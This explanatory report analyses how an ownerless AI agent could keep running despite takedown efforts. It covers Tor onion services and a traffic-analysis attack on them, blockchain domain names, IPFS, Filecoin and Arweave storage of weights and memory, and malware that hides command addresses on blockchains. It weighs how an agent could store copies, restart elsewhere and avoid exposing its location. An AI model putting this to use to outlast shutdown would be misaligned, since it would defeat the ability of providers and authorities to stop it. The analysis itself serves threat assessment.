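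Even with guards, an attacker could keep connecting to the server until a hostile relay landed in the second position, learn which guard the server was using, and then watch or seize that guard. Tor responded with vanguards, which extend the guard principle to relays further from the server. The default version, vanguards-lite, arrived with Tor 0.4.7 in 2022 and usually keeps a set of four relays for the second position. Full vanguards also keep a set of about eight for the third. Both versions make a hostile relay less likely to end up near the server, but an attacker can still avoid the need for a hostile relay by observing honest ones from outside.

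Attackers can also overwhelm an onion service with fake visits without knowing where its server is. In 2023 Tor introduced an optional defense against this flooding, based on proof of work. When the service is under strain, it requires each visitor's computer to solve a small puzzle and gives priority to those that put in more effort. This barely delays a single visitor, but an attacker making thousands of requests has to solve thousands of puzzles. The defense does not hide the server, and a large botnet can still do the work because its operators use other people's processors.

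Constantinides and Vassiliou (2026), in *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services*, tested an attack that works despite vanguards-lite. The attacker must observe one relay at a time, starting with an introduction point, while repeatedly connecting to the service. Each connection makes the observed relay contact the next one on the path to the server. The relay's other traffic keeps changing, so after enough connections only one address has appeared every time. The attacker then observes the relay at that address and repeats the process until the address found is the server's.

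The researchers tried this on the live network against their own service. Over six runs, tracing the whole path took between 60 and 382 connections. They waited 30 seconds between connections, so the waits totaled between half an hour and a little over three hours. The circuits they traced normally last 18 to 24 hours.

Constantinides and Vassiliou made the test easier by having their service choose relays that they ran. A real attacker would need access to the traffic at four relays chosen by the server, perhaps through each relay's hosting company or internet provider. The Fourteen Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of 14 countries, host about 75% of Tor's capacity, weighted by how often the software selects each relay. If a server chose each relay independently, about 32% of four-relay paths would lie entirely within those countries (0.75^4). Constantinides and Vassiliou do not claim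 that the governments cooperate in this way. They suggest rebuilding the circuits about every ten minutes, but have not yet tested that defense.

### How long onion services last

Constantinides and Vassiliou note that Tor's statistics show hundreds of thousands of version 3 addresses a day. A daily count does not show whether the same services return the next day, and many addresses may belong to short-lived programs rather than websites. Police cases provide firmer dates, but only for services prominent enough to attract a large investigation.

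| Service | Approximate lifetime | What is public about how police found it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Hosting | 2008 to 2013, five years | An IP address, with no explanation of how police got it |
| Silk Road | Early 2011 to October 2013, over two and a half years | An FBI account that specialists dispute |
| Silk Road 2.0 | November 2013 to November 2014, one year | Court papers linking the case to Carnegie Mellon's research |
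| Playpen | August 2014 to February 2015, six months | A foreign tip and a misconfigured server |
| Boystown | June 2019 or earlier to April 2021, nearly two years | Timing analysis, reported from case documents |
| Archetyp Market | May 2020 to June 2025, five years | General references to tracing money and examining digital evidence |

Police in several European countries and the United States shut down the drug market Archetyp in June 2025. It had lasted as long as Freedom Hosting, even though police had another decade of experience with Tor. These lifetimes measure how long a site ran before an investigation succeeded, which depends on when police began looking and how much they spent. They also include time when a site was small and nobody was trying to find it. They therefore cannot be used to predict how long an agent would last, especially one that caused less harm and drew less attention.

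### What an agent would gain from an onion service

An agent that only sends requests could use Tor as a person does with the Tor Browser, and the websites it contacted would see the address of the last relay. An onion service would be useful to it only if customers or other agents had to contact it. An onion service makes only outgoing connections, so it can run on a machine that has no public address or is behind a firewall that blocks incoming traffic.

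Tor is fast enough for selling text. Constantinides and Vassiliou timed connections to 16 onion services and found that joining the visitor's circuit to the server's took between 0.5 and 1.8 seconds on average. Bandwidth has grown substantially in recent years, and isabela and pavel wrote in 2024 that the network was faster than ever. Bollinger and colleagues estimated 5 million word fragments a day for a very active agent, which is only about 20 megabytes at four bytes each.

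Moving the model itself through Tor would be harder, because the weights can fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes and every byte would pass through several volunteers' connections. Splitting a model across machines that communicate through Tor would be even less practical, because each new word fragment depends on the previous one and the machines would have to exchange data for every fragment. If each exchange took half a second, a single stream of text could not exceed about 170,000 fragments a day. An agent would do better to run its model on one machine, or several in the same building, and send only the finished text through Tor.

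Tor can prevent an outsider from learning which provider to complain to, but it would not hide the agent from the provider renting out the agent's machine, which could see that the machine connects to Tor and could switch it off. When a server has a human operator, police who find it usually still have to establish who ran it. With an ownerless agent there might be no one to identify, and asking the provider to shut down the machine could end the matter unless the agent had a copy running elsewhere. A copy with the service's private key could bring the service back at the same address, and investigators would have to search again.

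An agent might also disclose its own location. Tor hides the route that messages take but does not filter their contents. Websites usually limit what visitors can do, but a visitor can ask an agent to do almost anything, including open a link or run a program. If the agent did so over its ordinary internet connection instead of through Tor, any server it contacted would see its real IP address.

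## Blockchain domain names and the resolvers and browsers they depend on, 2011 to 2026

Companies can take away ordinary domain names, and onion addresses, which nobody can revoke, are too long for most people to remember. Since 2011, several projects have tried to solve both problems by recording memorable names on a blockchain. These names are very hard to take from their holders, but most people reach them through a browser or web server whose operator can block them, and some operators have.

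### How an ordinary domain is seized

In the domain name system (DNS), each top-level domain, such as .org, has a registry that keeps the master list of its names and of the name servers that hold the address of each domain's website. In a guide to reporting abuse, CPH (2021), the group that represents registries and registrars within ICANN, lists remedies a complainant can request from these companies, such as suspending the name, changing its name servers so that the website stops working, or locking it so that the holder can't move it to another registrar.

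Police and courts can demand the same things. PIR, the .org registry, publishes figures on how it responds to these demands and lets holders appeal to a neutral third party. Suspending or redirecting a name does not remove the website's content, according to *How to report abuse and submit legal requests for .eu domain names* (2026), a leaflet from EURid, the .eu registry. An agent whose domain was suspended would keep running, but customers who knew only the name could not find it.

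### Namecoin and the .bit names

Namecoin, which began in April 2011, is a modified version of Bitcoin that also stores names. Its domain names end in .bit. Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues (2015) describe how users register names in *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design*. The user first publishes a hash of the chosen name combined with a random number. The hash conceals the name, so nobody watching the network can register it first. After at least 12 more blocks, or about two hours, the user publishes the name, the random number and the information to store, such as a server's address. The network checks that the name and random number match the hash.

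From then on, the network accepts a change only if the holder's private key has signed it. No registrar or registry can override that key. Police could still seize it, or a court could order a human holder to sign the name over. Anyone who controlled most of the network's computing power could also interfere with its records, and Kalodner and colleagues warned that a large enough group of Bitcoin miners could do this to Namecoin.

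A simpler way to lose a name is to stop renewing it. A .bit name expires after 36,000 blocks, about 250 days, and then anyone can claim it. If a provider evicted an agent and no copy of it elsewhere had both the key and the money to renew, the name would eventually expire.

Few .bit names led to a useful website. Kalodner and colleagues counted 119,624 names, of which only 9,354 had settings that could lead to a server. When they requested the front pages, 5,374 responded, but 4,629 of those belonged to three squatters, who register names hoping to resell them. After the researchers removed duplicates, error pages and nearly empty sites, 222 remained. Of these, 194 were also available at an ordinary domain, which left 28 that visitors could find only through .bit. The researchers looked only for ordinary web pages, so they would have missed a program that used a .bit name to find its server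 in some other way.

### Why OpenNIC stopped answering for .bit

Malware on an infected computer has to find the server that gives it orders, and if it uses an ordinary domain to do so, a registrar may suspend that domain. A .bit name is an alternative, and abuse.ch's *.bit - the next generation of bulletproof hosting* put its price at about $0.024. But a computer can't look up a .bit name without special software or a change to its DNS settings. Trend Micro's *.Bit Domain Used To Deliver Malware and other Threats* described this as the most obvious weakness for criminals, since an alert administrator can notice the change. It also reported that .bit was attracting less criminal use than expected.

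Users could look up .bit names through OpenNIC, a volunteer group that runs public DNS resolvers. OpenNIC's *.bit TLD* described this service as entirely centralized, with one server reading the Namecoin blockchain every 15 minutes and producing a list for the volunteers' resolvers.

Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists of addresses linked to spam and malware, had no registry it could ask to suspend .bit names, but it could blocklist the resolvers that answered for certain ones. By August 2017 it was also giving OpenNIC information about .bit names it considered bad. Taylor (2017) told operators on OpenNIC's mailing list that they could choose whether to use the information.

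OpenNIC's members voted 13 to 2 on 25 June 2019 to drop .bit, according to CriptoNoticias. In the ballot text, OpenNIC (2019) said that operators had found their domains blacklisted and their email blocked, and had received shutdown notices from their own providers. It added that police might hold OpenNIC responsible for child abuse material if they couldn't find the owner of a .bit site. OpenNIC mentioned no court order in the text.

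A Namecoin developer welcomed OpenNIC's vote in Namecoin's *OpenNIC does the right thing* (2019). The developer had earlier warned that a central service could endanger users who believed they were using a decentralized system. The vote left every .bit record on the blockchain, so people who ran Namecoin's own software could still look the names up.

Browser extensions offered another way to reach blockchain domains. In *Unravelling Ariadne's Thread* (2019), Patsakis, Casino and colleagues studied the security of these extensions, along with the names and users on Namecoin and a similar system, Emercoin. They used real-world data to confirm many of the threats they described.

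### ENS, Unstoppable Domains and Handshake

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that issues names ending in .eth for an annual fee. Unstoppable Domains, a company, sells names with endings such as .crypto and .wallet for a single payment. Handshake, which launched in 2020, has its own blockchain and auctions top-level domains. Ordinary DNS lookups start from a root list that ICANN coordinates, and that list does not include any of these systems.

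ENS has attracted squatters too. *Ethereum Name Service* (2021) analyzed the event logs that the ENS contracts produce and found thousands of squatting names.

The organizations behind these names also deal with ordinary domains. Unstoppable Domains is a registrar for them and, in *How to Report Domain Abuse*, invites reports of phishing and malware and explains how to appeal a takedown. In *Public Comments by ENS Labs, Ltd*, Urbelis (2025) wrote on behalf of the nonprofit that develops ENS and supported new ICANN rules against abusive domains. People were abusing ordinary domains to target ENS users every day.

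### One lookup, from browser to content

Most browsers can't look up .eth names, so readers of vitalik.eth, the blog of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, can type vitalik.eth.limo instead. This ordinary domain name leads to eth.limo, a free gateway run by a small American team.

eth.limo's *Everything you've wanted to know* explains what happens next. The gateway queries two ENS contracts. The first is a registry that shows where the name's records are, and the second holds the records themselves. One record, the content hash, identifies the website's files and the storage network that has them. The gateway fetches the files and returns them to the browser as a normal web page.

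The gateway reads the contracts through an RPC provider, whose server lets others read from and write to a blockchain. eth.limo added a second provider so that lookups could continue if the first failed.

| Step | Who can refuse | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| The browser tries to look up .eth directly | Browser maker or extension developer | The reader has to use a gateway |
| The browser looks up the gateway's ordinary domain | The reader's DNS resolver; the gateway's registrar or registry | Every .eth site at that gateway becomes unreachable |
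| The gateway accepts the request | Gateway operator; its cloud company | The operator can block one site, while the cloud company could shut down the whole gateway |
| The gateway reads the ENS contracts | RPC provider | The lookup fails unless another provider answers |
| The gateway fetches the files | Storage gateway; hosts of the files | The name works, but the page does not load unless another source has the files |

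Browsers with built-in support can skip the web gateway. Brave can look up .eth, .sol (from a similar service on the Solana blockchain) and several of Unstoppable's endings. Brave's policy lets it disable an ending over security problems or naming conflicts, and gives ICANN priority if ICANN issues the same ending. The Block's *Brave becomes first major web browser to introduce its own onchain domain* put Brave's share of the browser market at 1% in 2025. *ENS names on standard browser*, an older discussion on the ENS forum, lists Opera as another browser that supports .eth. Unstoppable Domains offers an extension for Chrome and Edge.

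A domain ending that ICANN accepted would work in every browser. Brave and Unstoppable Domains said in 2025 that they were exploring an application for .brave. A user later reported on Brave's forum that Unstoppable had dropped its plans to apply for any of its endings (*.brave domains no longer resolve on any browser by adding .site?*).

### When the gateway goes down

The eth.limo team also runs eth.link, an older gateway. These two gateways and a much smaller one handled about 242 million requests in the first three months of 2026. ForkLog (2026) says eth.limo provides access to 2 million sites, though the team itself refers to tens of thousands.

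In February 2026, the mobile carrier Verizon began blocking every eth.limo address in its DNS. According to eth.limo (2026), the cause was a mistaken entry in a threat list that Verizon obtained from the security company Infoblox. Infoblox removed the entry after the eth.limo team complained.

Two months later an attacker took over the gateway's domain by impersonating a team member to its registrar, easyDNS. The attacker changed the name servers at 2:23 a.m. on 18 April, and easyDNS reversed the changes about five and a half hours later. Resolvers that check the signatures on DNS records could reject the attacker's false answers, and eth.limo (2026) knew of no harm to users. The attack changed no ENS records. Buterin told readers to avoid the gateway and fetch the blog directly from IPFS, the peer-to-peer file network.

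ENS had already needed a lawsuit to keep eth.link. The registrar GoDaddy refused to renew the domain, and it went to another company, Manifold. A judge ordered a second registrar, Dynadot, to unlock it in July 2023, according to Blockworks' *ENS DAO approves $300k settlement to end eth.link domain lawsuit*. ENS's governing body, the ENS DAO, then agreed to pay Manifold $300,000 to settle, and later put the total legal expenses at about $1.2 million.

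Gateways also get the complaints that nobody can send to a registrar. eth.limo wrote in late 2024 that it was constantly handling abuse reports and was often the first contact for law enforcement. The team has had to explain to its cloud providers that it does not host the reported phishing and malware sites. It now checks requests against a shared list of malicious IPFS content. TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Blocks Abusive Content on its Ethereum Gateway* reported that Cloudflare likewise blocked access to such content through its own gateway, though it could not delete anything from Ethereum.

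Even a gateway that nobody has accused of a crime can face large legal bills. In August 2024 FBI agents investigating Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to make it harder to trace, delivered a subpoena to Ben Gibbs, eth.limo's chief executive. eth.limo's *Legal Update & Full Summary* says that Gibbs had to testify at the trial of Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, in July 2025. The eth.limo team had spent about $240,000 on lawyers by late 2024 and asked the DAO to reimburse it, warning that it might otherwise be unable to run the gateway.

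### Who sets the rules for a .eth name

The ENS DAO, an organization whose members vote with ENS tokens, controls the contracts that register and renew .eth names. A vote takes at least nine days, which the founder of ENS considered too slow in an emergency. In *Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*, nick.eth therefore proposed giving an eight-member Security Council two more powers, and the DAO agreed in 2026. The council can disable a whole top-level domain within ENS or a contract that registers .eth names. The council cannot use either power to transfer one person's name, and the DAO can reverse its decisions.

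Those powers have no expiry date, but the council's older power to cancel malicious DAO proposals was due to end on 24 July 2026. *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (avsa.eth) proposed extending it for two years, but the DAO voted no. *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* (katherine.eth, 2026) then proposed a replacement council whose members would have to pass identity and background checks. A court could identify these members if it wanted to give the council an order.

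The DAO also sets the price of keeping a name. ENS DAO's *ENSv2 Pricing* proposed raising the fee for names of five or more characters from $5 to $8 a year, or $27 for six years paid at once. The planned upgrade, ENSv2, would shorten the period for renewing an expired name from 90 days to 28, and the name would not work during that period. An agent that had no money for the month after its name expired could lose the name to someone else.

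Voting on whether to activate ENSv2 was due to end on 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ENS DAO Weighs .eth Upgrade That Would Halt New Registrations* (2026). A developer at ENS Labs told worried holders that they could keep and renew their existing names indefinitely without moving them to the new system. But resolvers would need an update to find the names that did move. The names will stay on Ethereum because in February ENS Labs canceled the separate blockchain it had planned for the new system, according to The Block's *ENS Labs scraps Namechain L2, shifts ENSv2 fully to Ethereum mainnet* (2026).

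### Software that needs no browser

Most of these refusals affect people using browsers. An agent, or any program trying to find it, can query the ENS contracts from its own code. In early 2026 eth.limo released a version of its gateway that anyone can run on their own machine. A program that uses this version needs no public web gateway, so a block on eth.limo's domain wouldn't affect it.

The program still needs a way to read the blockchain. It could keep its own copy, but the eth.limo team says the necessary software is neither easy nor cheap to run. An agent on a small budget would probably use RPC providers and switch to another if one refused its requests. That would make it much less dependent on any one company than a person who knows only how to add ".limo" to a name.

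But software also has less need for a memorable name. A program can store an onion address as easily as a .eth name, and some malware reads its instructions straight from a blockchain without using a name. A permanent name would help an agent mainly by letting customers find it after it moved to another machine. The agent would still lose many of its human customers if a popular gateway blocked it.

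A public record also helps anyone trying to stop the agent. eth.limo serves only static files, so a running agent needs a server somewhere. If its name points to that server's IP address, a complainant can read the address and contact the provider, and can do so again whenever the agent moves and updates the record. The agent could avoid this by pointing the name to an onion service, as nine of the .bit names in Kalodner and colleagues' study did.

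## Removing content from IPFS, Filecoin and Arweave, 2015 to 2026

The content hash in a .eth record identifies a website's files but not the computers that store them. Those files are often on IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, a peer-to-peer network dating from 2015. Two later networks, Arweave (2018) and Filecoin (2020), pay people in tokens to store files. On all three, a file's survival depends on someone having a reason to keep a copy.

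### Requesting a file by its hash

An ordinary web address leads to a particular server, and whoever runs that server decides what it returns. IPFS instead uses content addressing, which derives a file's address, called a content identifier or CID, from a hash of the file. Any node with a copy can answer a request for that CID. The reader's software hashes whatever arrives and rejects it if the result doesn't match the CID, so a host can withhold a file but can't secretly alter it.

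Editing a file gives it a new CID. If an agent saved its memory every night, each save would have a new address, and the agent would need something like a .eth record to point to the latest version. Even an unedited file can have several CIDs, because the CID also depends on the hash function and on how the software splits the file into blocks.

To find a copy, a node first queries the nodes it is already connected to, typically a few hundred. If none of them has the file, it searches a distributed hash table (DHT), an index spread across many nodes. Each entry, called a provider record, links a CID to a node that offers the file. A few central servers, called indexers, also hold these records and respond faster.

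Unlike a Freenet node, an IPFS node keeps only what its operator adds or downloads, and it may delete old downloads to free up space unless the operator has "pinned" them. People who don't want to leave a computer running can pay a pinning service to host their files. Once the last host deletes a file, users can no longer retrieve it by its CID.

Readers without IPFS software reach content through a gateway. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) counted 107 known gateways, including two major ones run by Protocol Labs, the company that has contributed most to IPFS. The network works without gateways, and anyone can run one without permission.

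### Paying strangers to keep a file

Protocol Labs also created Filecoin. According to its documentation, anyone can buy or offer storage on Filecoin, and no single entity controls the prices. In a standard contract, a provider agrees to store a file for a fixed term and deposits tokens as collateral. It must then regularly submit proofs to the blockchain that it still has the data, and it loses some of the collateral if it fails. The provider does not have to send the file to anyone to pass these checks, so it could collect its fee while ignoring requests for the file.

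Arweave's customers pay once to store data. According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026), the fee goes into an endowment that pays node operators, called miners, over time. Miners earn these payments by proving they can still read data from past blocks.

One payment can fund storage indefinitely only if storage keeps getting cheaper. If a year of storage costs c today and the cost falls by a fraction d each year, the total is:

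c + c(1 − d) + c(1 − d)² + … = c/d

If storage costs fall 5% a year, storing a file forever costs as much as storing it for 20 years at today's price. If costs stopped falling, the same sum would run out after 20 years. The endowment also holds Arweave's own token, AR, so a lasting fall in AR's price would reduce how much storage it could fund.

| | IPFS | Filecoin | Arweave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse an upload | A pinning service; nobody if the publisher runs a node | Each provider, before it accepts a contract | Each miner or upload service, though another may accept the file |
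| Who can stop storing it | Each host | Each provider, by breaking the contract or declining to renew it | Each miner |
| Who can refuse to deliver it | Each host and gateway | Each provider and gateway | Each miner and gateway |
| What deleting it costs the operator | At most a customer | Collateral and fees, if the contract is still running | Some chances to earn rewards |
| What remains if every public gateway blocks it | Anyone with IPFS software can fetch it from a remaining host | Providers can still deliver it directly | Miners still have it, and anyone can run a private gateway |

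### What a provider loses by deleting

Filecoin providers put up collateral, which gives them a reason to keep a file even after someone complains about it. In *Spec for content policy implementation*, ianjdarrow pointed out that a provider who deleted illegal content would fail its proofs and lose part of that collateral. He or she called this unfair and warned that attackers could exploit it, for example by paying a rival provider to store illegal material and then reporting it. Screening files at upload would help only a little, because people discover most bad content after a provider has stored it.

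A provider facing criminal charges would probably give up the collateral, but it might hesitate to do so over a disputed copyright claim. A later section covers the liability of node operators.

Filecoin's *Code of Conduct* bans illegal and infringing content from public infrastructure run by the Filecoin team. That rule does not cover independent providers, who choose which files to accept.

Arweave also leaves the decision to each operator. Arweave's *Transaction Blacklist* advises miners to adopt a content policy to protect their machines from material that may be illegal in their country. Miners can write their own policy with a tool called Shepherd or load a filter that the Arweave team publishes. A miner who leaves out one file can't use it to earn rewards, but one file is a tiny part of what the network stores. Dropping a file may therefore cost an Arweave miner less than it costs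 a Filecoin provider under contract, even though Arweave, unlike Filecoin, promises permanent storage. The file stays on Arweave unless every other miner with a copy drops it too.

AR.IO, a network of gateways to Arweave, calls complete removal a "practical impossibility" in *Content Moderation*. Each gateway may block any file, name or address. An earlier version of *Content Moderation* warned operators that overly restrictive policies could reduce their chance of earning rewards.

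### The denylist for IPFS gateways

The most detailed evidence on removing content from these networks concerns IPFS. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues studied how people report harmful files, who hosts the files and which gateways block them. They estimated that the network had about 30,000 online nodes in 152 countries. Counts vary with the method, and *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025) cites an earlier survey that found 44,000 nodes on average, though only some of them were reachable.

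Protocol Labs started a public denylist called badbits in 2021. Anyone can email a request to block a file, and if the review team agrees, it adds a hash of the file's CID to the list. Gateway software can hash each CID that a visitor requests and check the list for a match. Publishing only hashes makes it harder to use the list as a directory of harmful files, but the protection is weak. Sokoto and colleagues hashed CIDs they had collected from network traffic, including about a billion from one source, and identified the CIDs behind 99.98% of the list's roughly 410,000 entries.

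The researchers added CIDs from anti-phishing services and could download 368,762 of the listed files. About 88% were listed for copyright reasons. Most of these were academic papers and textbooks from "shadow libraries", which distribute them without permission. Phishing pages made up about 6%, terrorist material 0.06%, and possible child sexual abuse material less than 0.01%. These shares are estimates because a language model categorized the roughly half of the files that had no label from another source.

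Of the files Protocol Labs agreed to block, it added half to the blocklist within 24 hours of receiving a complaint. But files had circulated for an average of 713 days before they were listed, because complaints came late. Most of the phishing links that anti-phishing services caught were listed within a day of the content's first appearance.

An agent's encrypted backup might never prompt a complaint, because it would look like random data. IPFS nodes also respond only to requests for a specific CID, so an outsider can't simply browse what they hold.

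### Which gateways blocked the files

Other gateways can choose whether to use badbits. In January 2024 Sokoto and colleagues tested 431 gateways with daily samples of 10,000 CIDs, half from badbits and half from the anti-phishing lists. They checked whether each file was available without downloading it. Protocol Labs' gateways blocked nearly all the badbits files, while those run by large content delivery networks, companies that speed up websites by keeping copies around the world, blocked about 18%.

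Protocol Labs blocked none of the files that only the anti-phishing services had listed. Other public gateways blocked about 18% of these files on average, perhaps because security companies might otherwise block their whole domains. Spamhaus had put similar pressure on OpenNIC over .bit names.

Blocking a whole gateway is a crude remedy. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites, had blocked 56 gateways entirely, but about 95% were already offline. It allowed every listed file through the other gateways.

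The researchers then tested whether they could get around the gateways' blocks by requesting files in other ways. Rewriting a CID in an older format never worked. Requesting a blocked file through a folder that contained it worked on one gateway, which served 67 of the 68 files it had officially blocked. Four Protocol Labs gateways had failed a preliminary version of this test, and Protocol Labs fixed them after the researchers reported the problem.

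Giving the same file a new CID usually got it past a gateway's block. Of the 57 gateways that blocked at least one test file, 56 delivered files under new CIDs, and the method worked for 97.4% of the files those gateways normally blocked. The gateways compared identifiers and did not examine the files. But whoever creates a new CID also has to distribute it, because links to the old one still lead to a blocked page.

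Sokoto and colleagues proposed adding links from anti-phishing services to badbits automatically. In a simulation with past data, the enhanced list caught 227% more phishing files and cut the average time before a file was listed by 43%. They did not test the change on working gateways, and it would not catch a file that had already received a new CID.

They also suggested recording why each file is on the list and keeping separate versions for different countries, so that an operator could block phishing without adopting another country's copyright rules. They argued that web security companies should list CIDs instead of full gateway links, because anyone can open a blocked file through a different gateway.

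A later study, *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* (2025), found that Protocol Labs' gateways were still the only ones enforcing the badbits policy, and that some pinning services did little to check their customers' identities. An agent with a way to pay might therefore get a pinning account without identifying a responsible person.

### The hosts behind the gateways

When a gateway refuses to serve a file, the file stays on its host's disk. Denylists have had little effect on these hosts. Kubo's *content blocking* explains that Kubo, a standard program for running an IPFS node, can apply denylists but comes with none enabled. Sokoto and colleagues found that few node operators had adopted this feature.

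Two nodes together claimed to provide more than 60% of the listed files, but removing them would probably not have cleared those files from the network. Fewer than 0.1% of the files had only one host, and by the end of the study the indexer listed five to ten hosts for most of them. Some of those records may have been out of date, because the indexer did not delete them automatically.

Files also disappeared without anyone blocking them. Among files that both appeared and vanished during a ten-week period, half were gone from the DHT after about two days. This figure exaggerates how fast files disappear, because it leaves out the 40% that were already there at the start or still there at the end. The researchers suspected that most losses came from nodes going offline rather than takedowns.

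An attacker can also make a file hard to find without reaching any of its hosts. The DHT stores a file's provider records on the nodes whose IDs are numerically closest to its CID, similar to how Freenet places blocks. Someone who adds many nodes with IDs close to that CID can receive the records and ignore requests for them, much as researchers did with Tor's directory in 2013. In *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System*, Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues (2023) showed that this Sybil attack could block any chosen file at little cost. They also built a defense that detected 99.6% of attacks and stopped every one it detected, and said that future versions of IPFS would include it.

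The host still has the file during such an attack, and a reader who already knows the host's node can get it. An agent restoring its own backup might know which node to contact, but its customers probably would not.

### The companies that left

Several large IPFS services have closed or changed hands, usually for business reasons. Infura, whose servers many blockchain applications depend on, shut its public gateway on 10 August 2022, according to MetaMask's *Public gateway*. Cloudflare, a large network whose gateway Sokoto and colleagues tested, stopped running that gateway two years later. TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare IPFS ‘Takedowns’ Skyrocket, But Not For Long* reported a sharp rise in removal requests before the closure. Cloudflare redirected visitors to ipfs.io and dweb.link until 14 August 2024, when its old addresses stopped working.

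Shipyard, a group of IPFS developers that had separated from Protocol Labs, took over the traffic. Shipyard's *A Post Gateway World* (2026) announced that the group had begun redirecting people who opened links at those two gateways to a newer site, inbrowser.link. That site runs a small program in the visitor's browser that fetches the file and checks its hash. This reduces what a gateway operator has to handle, but inbrowser.link is an ordinary domain that a registrar could suspend.

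Protocol Labs then declined to renew Shipyard's funding. Wood and Schmahmann announced in *The end of IPFS at Shipyard* (August 2026) that the group would stop maintaining IPFS software and infrastructure on 30 September. Shipyard had hoped to add a way to host and retrieve files through Tor. IPFS can keep running without Shipyard's permission, but somebody has to fix its bugs and pay for the public servers that most readers use.

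NFT.Storage (2025), which preserves the images and other files linked to blockchain collectibles, passed to a new steward while the company that had run it wound down. Infura closed the rest of its IPFS business, including the private gateways it ran for customers, on 15 August 2026. Filecoin warned customers in *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026) that they could not recover files from Infura after that date. Filecoin was promoting its own storage as a replacement, but the warning was sound for anyone whose only copy was at Infura. An agent without an owner in that position would have had to notice the closure itself and move its files in time.

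### Storing a trillion-parameter model

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes. Filecoin advertised a price in August 2026 of about $4.55 per terabyte per month for two copies. If that price held for five years, storing the model would cost:

0.5 TB × $4.55 × 60 months = $136.50

The price is for Filecoin's newer Onchain Cloud service and excludes blockchain transaction fees. Providers in this service regularly submit proofs to the blockchain that they still have the data. Readers can fetch files through IPFS using the files' existing CIDs, so it can also act as a pinning service.

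IPFS itself charges nothing. If volunteers chose to store the model, the agent would pay nothing, but it could not make them keep storing it. A pinning service that charged $20 a month for that much space would cost $1,200 over the five years.

Arweave's miners quote a price at the time of upload, and the customer pays in AR, so the dollar cost changes with the market. At $5 a gigabyte, storing this 500-gigabyte model would cost the agent $2,500 upfront. Arweave would be cheaper than Filecoin over five years only if it charged less than about 27 cents a gigabyte, but its one-time fee is also meant to cover all the years after that, so the agent would not need money for renewals.

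Downloading the model would take at least 11 hours at 100 megabits per second, or 67 minutes at one gigabit per second. Slow or overloaded hosts could make it take much longer.

Bollinger and colleagues estimated that a very active agent could spend $75 a day on model output, so even the $1,200 pinning bill equals only 16 days of that spending. An agent that used a popular open-weight model could download it again instead of paying to store it. Its private memory would have no public copy, but is usually far smaller than the model. At Filecoin's advertised rate, storing one gigabyte for five years would cost about 27 cents, before transaction fees and any minimum charge.

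If the provider running an agent evicted it, the agent's weights and memory could remain on all three networks, but the agent would no longer be running. Another program or person would have to notice that it had stopped, rent a suitable machine, download the files, decrypt the memory and restart the agent.

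## Malware that takes its orders from public blockchains, 2019 to 2026

An agent restarted on a new machine would usually have a new network address, which its customers and any other copies of it would need to learn. Botnet operators have had the same problem for years, because defenders keep taking down their servers. Since 2019, some operators have posted each new server's address on a public blockchain, where nobody can delete it.

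### The server that gives the orders

A hijacked device does little without instructions, which it usually gets from a command server whose address is in the malware. *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes this channel as both essential to a campaign and its most fragile part. Once researchers know the address, the hosting company can cut off the server, the registrar can suspend the domain, and a court can order a seizure. Defenders can also redirect the malware's traffic to their own server, a technique called sinkholing, which lets them count the infected machines and warn their owners.

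Botnet operators have tried several ways around this. Some malware uses a formula to generate hundreds or thousands of domain names, and the operators need to register only one, but defenders learned to work out the formula and predict the names. Other operators used .bit names, or peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected machines pass orders directly to each other. Even peer-to-peer botnets can be vulnerable. Sality, which dated from 2003, had more than 15,000 machines when police and the security company CrowdStrike sinkholed them, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*.

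Another method is the dead drop, in which a botnet operator leaves a server's address in a public place for the malware to collect. The operator might use a social media post, but the platform can delete it. On a blockchain, the operator publishes the address, often encrypted, in a transaction that nobody can delete. The malware reads the address and connects to the server. If defenders take that server down, the operator publishes a new address.

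### Glupteba's backup channel on Bitcoin

By 2019, the Glupteba botnet was using Bitcoin as a backup way to find its servers. If the ordinary server addresses failed, the malware searched Bitcoin for transactions involving three of the operators' wallets and decrypted a new address from those transactions, according to The Hacker News (2021). Google (2021) said in its legal complaint that the botnet had infiltrated more than a million computers and other devices. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2021), it stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected machines.

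In December 2021 Google tried to shut down Glupteba. It removed about 63 million Google Docs files that the operators had used to distribute malware, along with 1,183 Google accounts, 908 cloud projects and 870 advertising accounts, according to The Record's *Google disrupts Glupteba botnet, files lawsuit against two Russians*. Google also worked with Cloudflare and other companies to take down command servers. It sued two men it believed were in Russia, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, and won a default judgment in November 2022.

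Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* acknowledged that these measures might not stop the botnet completely. The operators still had their Bitcoin wallets and could use them to send any machine still infected to a new server. The security company Nozomi Networks reported in December 2022 that a new Glupteba campaign had begun that June. Google's action had therefore interrupted the botnet for some months, at most about six.

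*Illegal Content and the Blockchain* (Schneier on Security, 2021) discussed another botnet that, like Glupteba, used Bitcoin. Akamai, a company that speeds up and protects websites, found the botnet.

### EtherHiding

In October 2023 the security company Guardio described EtherHiding, a technique that puts malicious code, or directions to it, in a smart contract. Google's researchers trace it to September 2023 and a criminal group they call UNC5142. The group broke into WordPress websites and added a short script. When someone visited, the script fetched more code from a contract on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The visitor then saw a fake message that Chrome needed an update. Anyone who accepted it installed malware, usually a program that stole passwords.

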